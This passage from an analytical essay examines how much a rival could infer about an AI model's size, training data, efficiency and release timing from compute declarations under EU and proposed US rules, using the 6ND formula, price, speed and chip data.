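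The estimate is furthest off for very small models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked calculations for several unnamed models. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. With r = 20, the estimate from its compute total of 1.3×10^23 FLOP would be 33 billion parameters, 55 times the true number. Another model in the guidelines was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. A rival who had the right D for that model, about 10 trillion, would still greatly overestimate how much text its developer owned.

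### What mixture of experts hides

A rival may want to know both the active and the total parameter counts of a mixture-of-experts model. The active count largely determines how much computation each answer takes, while the total determines how much memory a server needs to hold the model. N in the 6ND formula is the active count, so a rival would have to guess the total from it.

The ratio of total to active parameters varies widely. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model of this type, has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, a factor of 3.6. The factor is 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a factor of 27. So even a rival who knew that a model had exactly 40 billion active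 parameters could only narrow its total to between about 140 billion and 1.3 trillion.

The familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is not a reliable guide to the total parameter count of a mixture of experts. Some models come close to it. Epoch AI's table gives 22 tokens per total parameter for DeepSeek-V3 and 18 for Hunyuan-Large, and the figures in the DeepSeek-V4 report give 21 for Pro. But the same calculation gives 113 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 45 for the largest K2-Horizon model, so the agreement looks like a coincidence. Using the ratio to estimate total parameters also requires D, which is one of the things the rival is trying to find.

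Mixture of experts also makes a high r more attractive, because the inactive parameters let a model store more without adding much computation per token. *K2-Horizon* offers an unusually clean comparison between a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 36 billion, of which under 5 billion are active. Both were trained on identical batches of text. By the end of pre-training, the sparse model was only 1.2 to 3.7 points behind on four standard tests, though it had about one-seventh of the active parameters and therefore used about one-seventh of the compute. The sparse model also used a new kind of attention, so the mixture of experts may not fully explain this result.

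A rival who knew only the two compute totals would conclude that the sparse model was 2.6 times smaller than the dense one (the square root of 7). In fact, its active part is seven times smaller and its full size is slightly larger. Published test scores would not be enough to determine the sizes either. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 did much better than Llama 3.1 405B on multilingual, programming and mathematics tests, although Llama has 11 times as many active parameters.

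### Compute outside the main run

The errors described so far come from how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. Others arise because developers used part of the compute outside the main training run.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, is the stage that matters most. In a 2025 post written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that this stage took one-fifth as much compute as pre-training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and probably less than 10 per cent as much for OpenAI's o1. If a declared total includes an extra fifth and a rival treats it all as pre-training, the rival's estimate of N will be about 10 per cent too high. The estimate will be 41 per cent too high if reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, and double the true value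 if it takes three times as much.

The same post reports that compute for this kind of training had been growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. That pace cannot have lasted, because even the slower rate would multiply compute by 250 in a year. But a fivefold increase would have been enough for this training to match pre-training in R1-Zero's total, so a rival in 2026 can't assume that the correction is still small.

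Reinforcement learning also fits the formula badly. The model writes an attempt, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from that token takes another six. A token that the model discards takes only two. Dividing such a total by 6N gives a token count that matches neither the text the developer collected nor the text the model produced.

Distillation raises a different problem. A smaller student model learns from the detailed outputs of a larger teacher, as Meta's smaller Llama 4 models did from one called Behemoth. The student's own run still takes about 6ND, but running the teacher takes compute too. If the teacher has ten times the student's active parameters and processes each training token once, it adds 20N per token to the student's 6N. If the declared total includes both, the student will look about twice as large as it is, because √(26/6) is 2.1. Leaving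 out the teacher improves the size estimate, but the total then understates the compute the developer needed to build the model.

The compute needed to generate synthetic data depends on the model that writes it, which may be unrelated to the one being trained. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. The K2-Horizon developers included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in their pre-training data. If a model with 30 billion active parameters had written them all and the developers had kept every sample, generation would have taken 6×10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the training compute of the largest K2-Horizon model. If they had kept only one sample in ten, it would have taken 6×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the training compute. A rival with the right r who mistook the total for generation and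 training for training compute alone would overestimate N by 12 per cent if every sample was kept and by 87 per cent if one in ten was.

### What a total has to include

How much of this is included in the declared figure depends on the counting rules. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set out how it intends to apply the AI Act, which it has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Under them, a developer deciding whether a model passes the 10^25 threshold should count all the compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

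The developer may estimate training compute from the use of its chips or from the operations the model requires. The guidelines give the formula 6PD for the second method, where P is the total number of parameters, and limit it to some dense language models. Without this limit, the formula would count all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 and give 6.0×10^25 FLOP. That is 18 times the figure for its active parameters and well above a threshold that the main training run did not reach.

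An estimate is acceptable if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The developer must also document the method, assumptions and uncertainty. The 30 per cent margin does little to hide a model's size. If a developer reports 3.5×10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 2.5×10^24 to 4.6×10^24. But the estimate of N varies with the square root of compute, so it moves by at most 16 per cent, far less than the fivefold error for Qwen2.5-32B.

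The margin matters more near a threshold. The main run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes to 9.7×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, 3 per cent below the 10^25 threshold. Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero would take the total above the threshold, and a more careful count of the compute used for attention might too. Whether a developer in this position has to notify the Commission could therefore depend on choices that have little to do with the model's size.

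The guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer keeps private, including discarded samples, but not synthetic data that anyone can access. The K2-Horizon developers published their synthetic data, so they would not have to count the compute used to generate it, while a competitor who made the same data and kept it private would.

The guidelines have a similar quirk in how they treat specialised versions of a model. They count the training of models whose parameters are merged but exclude the training of models that serve as teachers in distillation. The K2-Horizon developers used reinforcement learning to train five experts from their largest model, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, and then merged the experts' parameters into one model. The DeepSeek-V4 developers also trained specialists but transferred their abilities through distillation.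 On a plain reading, DeepSeek could leave out compute that the K2-Horizon team would have to report, even though both used it for much the same purpose.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for stricter accounting. Under these principles, a developer should count everything it spends on a project, including on teacher models and abandoned attempts. It may exclude open resources that others made and work done solely to reduce risks to society, and it may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical. It should file an itemised report that an auditor can check. Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute and update both regularly.

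| Use of compute | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted, unless solely to reduce risks to society |
| Private synthetic data | Counted, with discarded samples | Counted |
| Public synthetic data | Need not be counted | Not counted if made by others |
| Training a teacher model | Need not be counted | Counted |
| Training a reward model, which scores attempts in reinforcement learning | Need not be counted | Counted |
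| Failed or exploratory experiments | Need not be counted | Abandoned versions counted; basic research unclear |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not be counted | Counted |

The last row matters because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, or a third more compute. The Commission allows but does not require developers to leave out this extra compute, so one developer could report a third more than another for an identical run.

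The main argument for counting broadly is that developers will exploit a narrow rule. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, its teacher model. They also criticize guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for excluding repeated calculations and discarded branches of development. But a broad count is harder to define and check, since research at a large developer rarely belongs to one model alone. The Commission's list of exclusions seems a reasonable compromise on workload, but it gives developers some reason to move compute from counted activities to excluded ones.

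A narrow total is the most useful to a rival estimating the finished model's size, because it is close to 6ND for that model. A single cumulative total also includes compute used for teacher models, generated text and failed attempts, which the rival cannot separate out. Requiring the cumulative total would therefore leave the fewest loopholes and also reveal the least about the model.

Itemised reports undo this protection if a rival obtains them. With separate lines for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the rival can discard whatever doesn't fit the formula. The rival can also learn from the individual lines. For the largest K2-Horizon model, pre-training took about 2.1×10^24 FLOP and the mid-training that followed took 2.7×10^23. Both stages used the same active parameters, so dividing one figure by the other cancels N and shows that mid-training used about an eighth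 as much text. The reinforcement learning line would show how heavily a developer was investing in that method, which a competitor might value more than the parameter count.

But separate lines still don't reveal N. A rival who used only the pre-training line and assumed 250 tokens per parameter would conclude that the largest K2-Horizon model had 38 billion active parameters, when it has 24 billion.

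## Combining the total with other clues

A rival only has to guess the tokens-per-parameter ratio, r, if it has nothing better. The formula C = 6ND links three quantities, so anyone who has the total and a separate estimate of either the active parameters or the tokens can calculate the other:

D = C/(6N)

N = C/(6D)

This works well when the inputs are good. Epoch AI's total for DeepSeek-V3 is 3.4×10^24 FLOP, and the model has 37 billion active parameters. The formula then gives 15.3 trillion training tokens, within 4 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported. Guessing r = 20 instead would have given 3.4 trillion.

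However, errors in the total now carry over in full, because there is no square root to reduce them. If the total is 30 per cent too high, so is the estimate of D. If a third of a cumulative total was used for stages other than the main run, the rival will overestimate the tokens by half. As before, the estimate of N must be for active parameters.

### How good an outside estimate has to be

Suppose a developer declares 5×10^25 FLOP. The rival assumes that r, the number of training tokens per active parameter, is between 40 (roughly that of Llama 3.1 405B) and 550 (roughly that of Qwen2.5-32B). This range excludes small, fast models such as DeepSeek's Flash series. If the assumption is right, the model has between 123 and 456 billion active parameters and was trained on 18 to 68 trillion tokens.

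Suppose the rival also has an outside estimate of 200 billion active parameters, accurate to within a factor of 1.5. The parameter count N is then between 133 and 300 billion, and dividing the declared compute C by 6N gives 28 to 63 trillion training tokens. The highest figure is now about 2.3 times the lowest, compared with 3.7 times before. The rival also learns something about the developer's strategy, because r, the number of training tokens per active parameter, must be between about 90 and 470.

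A slightly less accurate estimate is much less useful. If the figure of 200 billion is accurate only to within a factor of 2, the formula gives 21 to 83 trillion tokens, a wider range than the assumption about r gave on its own. Applying both limits leaves 21 to 68 trillion, which is barely narrower than the range from r alone. An equally rough estimate near one end of the expected range is more useful, because it rules out most of the other end.

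| What the rival has besides C = 5×10^25 | Active parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assumption that r is between 40 and 550 | 123 to 456 billion | 18 to 68 trillion |
| 200 billion active parameters, within a factor of 1.5 | 133 to 300 billion | 28 to 63 trillion |
| 200 billion active parameters, within a factor of 2 | 123 to 400 billion | 21 to 68 trillion |
| 400 billion active parameters, within a factor of 2 | 200 to 456 billion | 18 to 42 trillion |
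| An exact figure of 40 trillion tokens | 208 billion | 40 trillion |

Without the declared total, a rival who had the estimate of 133 to 300 billion parameters could only multiply that estimate by the range of r, which gives 5 to 165 trillion tokens.

### Price and generation speed

A model with fewer active parameters is usually cheaper to run, so its developer can charge less for it. It also tends to be faster, because the chips must read the active parameters from memory for every token they generate. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives the example of GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters. In a compact 4-bit format, these take up about 21 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can read 64 terabytes per second, so without techniques that produce several tokens at a time, it could generate at most 3,047 tokens per second for a single user.

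A rival can reverse this calculation to estimate a model's active parameters from its speed, but the result is only an upper limit. If it measured 100 tokens per second and assumed the same server and format, it could conclude that the model had fewer than about 1.2 trillion active parameters. Actual speeds are far below the maximum because developers process many users' requests together, which makes each token cheaper but slower to produce.

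Batching also changes what the speed depends on. In a lecture for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the engineer Reiner Pope explained that a server handling a batch has to read all the model's parameters, not just the active ones, because different tokens in the batch need different experts. It also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation so far. Two models with the same number of active parameters can therefore run at different speeds if one has more experts or its users write longer prompts.

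*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) combines these effects in a theoretical model. The calculation takes a language model's architecture and a type of chip as inputs, then searches for the batch size and arrangement of chips that give the highest speed at each cost per token. The result for each language model is a curve of speed against cost, on which a provider can choose to be fast and expensive or slow and cheap. A rival has to work backwards from a single point, the advertised price and measured speed, without knowing the provider's profit margin or which chips it uses.

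Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, had already tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charging $10 per million output tokens, while the earlier GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Erdil calculated how cheaply scaled-down versions of GPT-4 could run on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters in total. He said this figure could easily be off by a factor of 2. He started from a size for GPT-4 that OpenAI never confirmed, and assumed that GPT-4o has the same proportion of active parameters as GPT-4.

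Prices also reflect commercial decisions. Hosted open-weight models offer a way to check this, since their sizes are public and several companies sell access to each one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares their prices and finds that models with similar active parameter counts can have different prices. Many hosts also charge close to the original developer's own price, which suggests that they use it as a reference point. In that case, a rival who collects prices from ten hosts doesn't have ten independent measurements of cost.

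Response times are harder for a developer to set at will, but they depend on design as well as size. In 2026, Epoch AI measured how long OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took to begin answering prompts of different lengths. GPT-6.1 Sol took 77 per cent longer than GPT-6 Sol on prompts of about 50,000 tokens but 13 per cent less time at about 850,000. A rival who used response time to judge which model is larger would therefore reach opposite conclusions at the two lengths. Delay also grew faster than prompt length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models but almost in proportion to it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. This suggests that Anthropic's model uses much less full attention, a clue that would help a rival correct 6ND for the compute that attention adds.

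Li (2026) says in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that estimates based on price and speed are uncertain by a factor of 2 or more, in line with Erdil's caution about GPT-4o. The factor of 1.5 in the worked example is therefore optimistic for an outsider. It may be more realistic for a competing developer, which knows what its own models cost to run on similar chips.

### Estimates of the full model size

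Other methods estimate the total parameter count. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the internal width of an OpenAI model through its public interface. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that most commercial providers have since restricted the information that such methods need. The researchers could still estimate the total parameter count of open models with more than 3 billion parameters, with an average error of about 53 per cent.

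Li's own method estimates a model's size from the facts it has memorized. The year an obscure museum opened cannot be deduced, so a model has to store it, and the number of facts a model can store depends on how many parameters it has. Li tested 93 open-weight models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and related their scores to their sizes. An estimate made this way has a 90 per cent chance of being within about a factor of 3 of the true size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a related idea to calculate a minimum size from how well a model continues famous texts that almost every developer trains on.

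The results can differ a lot from those based on price. An early version of Li's estimates put GPT-4o at about 720 billion parameters, more than three times Erdil's figure, although the two margins of error overlap between about 240 and 400 billion. Li has since changed the scoring method and acknowledges that estimates for individual models depend on it.

For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that test scores followed total parameters more closely than active ones, which makes the method hard to combine with a compute total. The published models compared earlier have 3.6 to 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, so even an exact total parameter count would leave the number of tokens uncertain by a factor of about nine. A rival might do better to estimate active parameters from the compute total and total parameters with Li's method.

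Some analysts combine several of these clues. Thompson (2026), whose public table covers more than 800 models, uses prices, test scores, chip supply, news reports and private conversations with developers. He says a published estimate of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. His best-documented success is an estimate of 3 trillion parameters for both Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI's chief executive later confirmed. This is encouraging, but it counts as only one correct estimate of total parameters, because the two models share the same base.

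### What developers publish about their data

A rival could instead start from the number of tokens. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the template asks them to place the amount of text in one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares 11 summaries published up to July 2026. Six are in the top band, including those for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5. The summary for SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is also in the top band.

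The top band has no upper limit, so it gives the rival only a minimum for D and therefore a maximum for N. In the worked example, more than 10 trillion tokens would mean fewer than 833 billion active parameters. The rival had already ruled out anything above 456 billion, so it learns nothing new. With the same assumption about r, the minimum helps only when the declared total is below about 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

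The middle band would be far more revealing at this level of compute. With 5×10^25 FLOP and fewer than 10 trillion tokens, the model would need more than 833 billion active parameters, which would surprise a rival who expected at most 456 billion. But this holds only if the band counts every token processed, including repeats. If a developer reported a collection of 9 trillion tokens and trained on it four times, D would be 36 trillion and the model would have about 230 billion active parameters. Nobody has audited the figures, and there are separate bands for text, images, audio and video, while D covers them all.

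An exact token count would be a much better clue. In the worked example, a published figure of 40 trillion tokens would give 208 billion active parameters, with no more error than the total itself. But most developers who publish exact counts also publish their models' parameter counts. Moonshot AI, for example, reported about 15 trillion text and image tokens for Kimi K2.5, whose weights are open.

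A rival should also be careful with other people's estimates of D. Thompson multiplies an estimated parameter count by an assumed ratio of data to parameters, then adjusts the result using what developers have said about their chips, compute and data. If the adjustment is small, putting his estimate of D into N = C/(6D) gives a value of N that mostly reflects the parameter count and ratio he started with.

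### Chips and electricity

A rival who knows the type of chip and the number of chip-days can estimate C separately from the declared total. Because utilisation is usually between 30 and 50 per cent, this estimate is accurate to within about 30 per cent either way. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so a run of 1.46 million H100-days would use between 3.7×10^25 and 6.2×10^25 FLOP. The declared total of 5×10^25 would be consistent with this estimate, as it corresponds to a utilisation of 40 per cent.

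The check is only as reliable as the information about how the developer used the chips. Chips can often work much faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 chip for a week. Its developers didn't report the numerical precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, and these details could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4.

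Chip-days can also help separate the main training run from the rest of a cumulative total. Suppose a developer declares 5×10^25 FLOP across all stages, and a rival learns that the main run took 800,000 H100-days. That run then used between 2.1×10^25 and 3.4×10^25 FLOP, or roughly 40 to 70 per cent of the total. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, that range implies 17 to 29 trillion tokens, whereas the full total would imply 42 trillion. The rival can also estimate roughly how much compute the developer uses for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and other work outside the main run.

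Electricity use is a weaker clue because it requires more assumptions. Epoch AI estimates a training run's power draw by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 1.4 kilowatts with these overheads, so 1.46 million chip-days would use about 48 gigawatt-hours.

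To estimate compute from electricity use, the rival has to know the type of chip, reverse these steps and assume a utilisation. Rated power is a maximum, so if the chips drew less, the rival would underestimate the chip-days and hence the compute. But a reading for the whole data centre may include other work, which would make the estimate too high. Even a perfect reading would only confirm C.

### How efficiently a developer trains

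A rival can also compare the declared total with the model's test scores, which are usually public, to judge how much capability the developer gets from its compute. This may be more useful to know than the model's size, because a developer that gets better results from the same compute probably has methods worth learning about.

A declared total is particularly useful for judging a model's efficiency because it doesn't depend on the model's test scores. Outsiders sometimes estimate compute from those scores, and using such an estimate to judge efficiency would be circular. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to scores.

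Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison at MIT for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected for random guessing, and calculated most models' compute as 6ND. They then fitted a regression, which divides each score into contributions from several sources:

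log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y/(1−y)). This scale accounts for the 100 per cent ceiling on scores, which makes further gains harder near the top. The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. The period effect captures improvements that spread across the whole field, the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage over small developers, and the remainder is specific to the model.

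Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. Microsoft's effect is 1.41, so its models scored as well as small developers' models trained with about 61 times as much compute. DeepSeek's multiple was 2.3. Across the field, reaching a given score took 7.5 times less compute in late 2024 or early 2025 than in the first year of the data.

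At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences to compute. They base this on the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, for which compute accounted for 77 and 88 per cent of performance. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. The gaps of up to 61 times therefore come mainly from smaller models, whose developers have more room to make up for limited compute with better methods.

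The result for the frontier rests on uncertain data. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used Alan Thompson's estimates of parameters and tokens for 16 proprietary models, including GPT-4.5. Compute was still the main factor when they excluded those models. But the best late model left was DeepSeek-V3, which they entered at 10^25.8 FLOP. That matches 6ND with all 671 billion parameters, while using only the active parameters gives 10^24.5. With the same coefficient, correcting this would reduce compute's contribution to DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama 2 70B from 1.5 to about 0.5 on the log-odds scale, so much of the apparent effect of scale would instead be the effect of better methods.

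The estimates for the leading closed developers are also imprecise. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all appear more efficient than small developers, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Declared totals would remove one source of that uncertainty, because a rival could use actual compute figures where Mertens and colleagues had to guess.

Comparing two individual models would still be unreliable. Suppose two developers each declare 5×10^25 FLOP, and their models score 70 and 60 per cent. According to the regression, the second developer would have needed about 3.6 times as much compute to match the first. But Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. This gap is well within that spread, so a rival would need totals for several of a developer's models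 before drawing a conclusion about that developer's methods.

Even a reliable gap would show a rival only that a competitor had found an advantage, not which technique produced it. The developer effect combines everything that raises scores without adding to the recorded compute, including cleaner data, better fine-tuning, good engineering and using a larger model as a teacher. It can also reflect preparation for a particular kind of test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with difficult mathematics problems, the 41-fold spread between models grew to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

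Some apparent efficiency may also come from incomplete accounting. The smallest major-developer model to score 15 per cent was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less than the first model to reach that score. That total is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left, so the figure leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities. If the declared total included the larger model's training, Nvidia would look much less efficient, even though its methods would be the same.

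Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer, complicate the comparison further. Mertens and colleagues excluded these models because the study's data didn't include the compute a model uses while answering. A rival studying models from 2026 would have to test them with reasoning switched off, where the developer allows it, or find a way to count that compute too.

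## What timing reveals about training runs and release dates

A rival who obtains a compute declaration early may learn of a model months before its launch. If the rival also knows roughly how many chips the developer has, it can use the declared total to estimate how long training will take, then add the usual delay between training and launch to estimate the release date. This calculation starts from the date of the declaration, which means something different under the European rules than under those the United States proposed in 2024.

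### When declarations fall due

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate the cumulative training compute before it starts the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it should keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or looks likely to.

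The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer calculated it. Rounding changes the figure by 5 per cent at most, much less than the 30 per cent error that the guidelines allow in the estimate. The guidelines don't ask for a start date or a number of chips. But a developer that calculated the total from its chips might describe the chips and the planned running time, and a rival who saw that description would not need to estimate how long the run would take.

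A developer can also argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the stricter obligations. The Commission strongly advises developers who do this to include any information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as the number of parameters, the number of training examples and forecast test results. A developer that contests the classification before training could therefore give the Commission the parameter and example counts before the model exists.

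Suppose the Commission receives a notification on 15 March. If the developer followed the guidelines, it made its estimate on 1 March or later, so the main run cannot have started before then. It could start much later, because the guidelines set no limit on how far ahead a developer may plan. A notification may also come late in development, when further training takes a smaller model over the threshold, and then the launch could be only weeks away. A total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP might be such a case, but 3×10^26 FLOP almost certainly isn't.

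The notification also suggests that the developer plans to do business in Europe. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty covers models that a developer is going to place on the EU market, including models used internally to provide a product or service. A rival that sees no notification can't rule out that a large run is under way, because the developer may be training a model for research or for other markets.

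The American proposal, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would instead have required a quarterly notice from any company that was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. It also covers large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024). After each notice, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have sent the company questions about its training plans, security and safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal does not list an exact compute total among the contents of a notice, so BIS would probably have had to ask for one.

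| | EU guidelines (2025) | US proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Due date | Within two weeks of expecting to pass the threshold | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Plans covered | Any model expected to pass the threshold | Runs planned for the next six months |
| Compute figure | Two significant figures | Not specified in the notice |
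| Computing clusters | Not part of the notification | Reported above 10^20 operations per second |

Because the American due dates were fixed, a rival would have learned only from a notice's contents, not its date. A notice due on 15 April had to cover plans up to 15 October. A run planned for 14 October would have appeared in that notice, six months ahead, while one planned for 16 October need not have appeared until the July notice, three months ahead. If developers planned early enough, BIS and anyone else who obtained the notices would always have had between three and six months' warning.

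### What the industry said about the American proposal

The proposal was still not final in mid-November 2024, and two months later the new administration revoked the executive order it was based on. No final rule appears to have followed. The comments that trade associations filed in October 2024 are still useful because they show which parts of early reporting the industry objected to.

Most objections to the reporting frequency concerned workload. BIS expected the rule to cover up to 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) called this a vast underestimate and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) also wanted one or two reports a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted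 only one, since each report would need contributions from engineers, safety testers, lawyers and staff who forecast customers' demand for compute.

All three associations also worried about confidentiality. BIS had proposed treating the information as confidential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that bars disclosure unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. CCIA and the Chamber asked for an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether the information would be exempt. CCIA and SIIA also objected to sending the notices by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment adds little protection if the password arrives in the same inbox, and it wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated system with strict access controls.

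None of the three argued that frequent notices would themselves expose a developer's schedule. They treated frequency as a burden and secrecy as a matter of storing the notices securely, but the two are connected because more frequent notices give an intruder more recent plans.

Less frequent notices would also have changed when BIS learned about training runs. With two notices a year and the same six-month outlook, every run planned far enough ahead would still have appeared in a notice before it started, although sometimes only just before. With one notice each April, a run that started in November would not have appeared until the following spring, when the developer could already have finished training and launched the model. Two notices a year therefore seem reasonable, but one a year would have defeated much of the purpose unless BIS had also asked about plans further ahead.

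The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly notices might miss sudden breakthroughs, and it recommends additional reports outside the normal schedule. These would help a verifier, but their dates would reveal something again, because a rival who learned of an unscheduled report could infer that a developer's plans had just changed.

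### From a total to the length of a run

A rival who already has the total, C, can rearrange the chip-based estimate of training compute to find the running time:

run length in seconds = C / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Suppose a developer declares a total of 3×10^26 FLOP and plans to use 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Together the chips perform 8×10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes 3.75 million seconds, or about 43 days.

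Doubling the number of chips halves the running time, and errors in any of the inputs carry over in full.

| Chips | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 116 days | 87 days | 69 days |
| 200,000 | 58 days | 43 days | 35 days |
| 400,000 | 29 days | 22 days | 17 days |

The formula works well when a developer has disclosed which chips it used and how many. According to its technical report, DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, using 2.664 million chip-hours, which comes to 54 days. With Epoch AI's total of 3.4×10^24 FLOP and 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives 49 days. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B on clusters of up to 16,384 H100 chips, which comes to at least 78 days. The formula gives 68. Both estimates are a little low. A rival would have more trouble estimating the length of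 a training run if the developer kept its chip count secret.

A rival might be able to count the chips in a developer's data centres, but the developer also uses chips to serve customers and run experiments. If the developer has 400,000 chips and uses only half of them for the main run, a rival that assumes it is using all of them will expect training to end after 22 days instead of 43.

The American proposal would have supplied much of the missing information. It would have required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, and the order behind it called for each cluster's location and total computing power. The 200,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of 2×10^20 operations per second, so their owner would have had to report them. Someone with both the compute total and the cluster report would have had to guess only the utilisation.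 If the developer trained on the whole cluster and nothing else, that person could have estimated that the run lasted between 35 and 58 days.

Peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers as well as the type of chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second for an H800 with 16-bit numbers and 1.513×10^15 with 8-bit numbers. A rival that assumed 16-bit numbers when the developer used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would overestimate the running time by about half.

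Utilisation can also fall well below the range in the table. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower connections between chips. At those rates, the run in the example would take 50 to 116 days on 200,000 chips.

For reinforcement learning they assume only 5 to 20 per cent, because the model spends much of its time writing attempts. An appendix to the same analysis uses 1 to 10 per cent. If the declared total of 3×10^26 FLOP is cumulative and 30 per cent of it goes on reinforcement learning, the other 70 per cent takes 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The reinforcement learning then takes another 26 days on the same chips at 20 per cent utilisation, or 104 days at 5 per cent. Training therefore takes between 56 and 134 days in total, while a rival who treated the declared total as a single pre-training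 run would have expected 43.

### From the end of training to a release date

After training ends, a developer normally has to test the model, refine its behaviour and prepare enough chips to serve it before release. Developers rarely disclose when training ended, so evidence on how long these steps take is limited.

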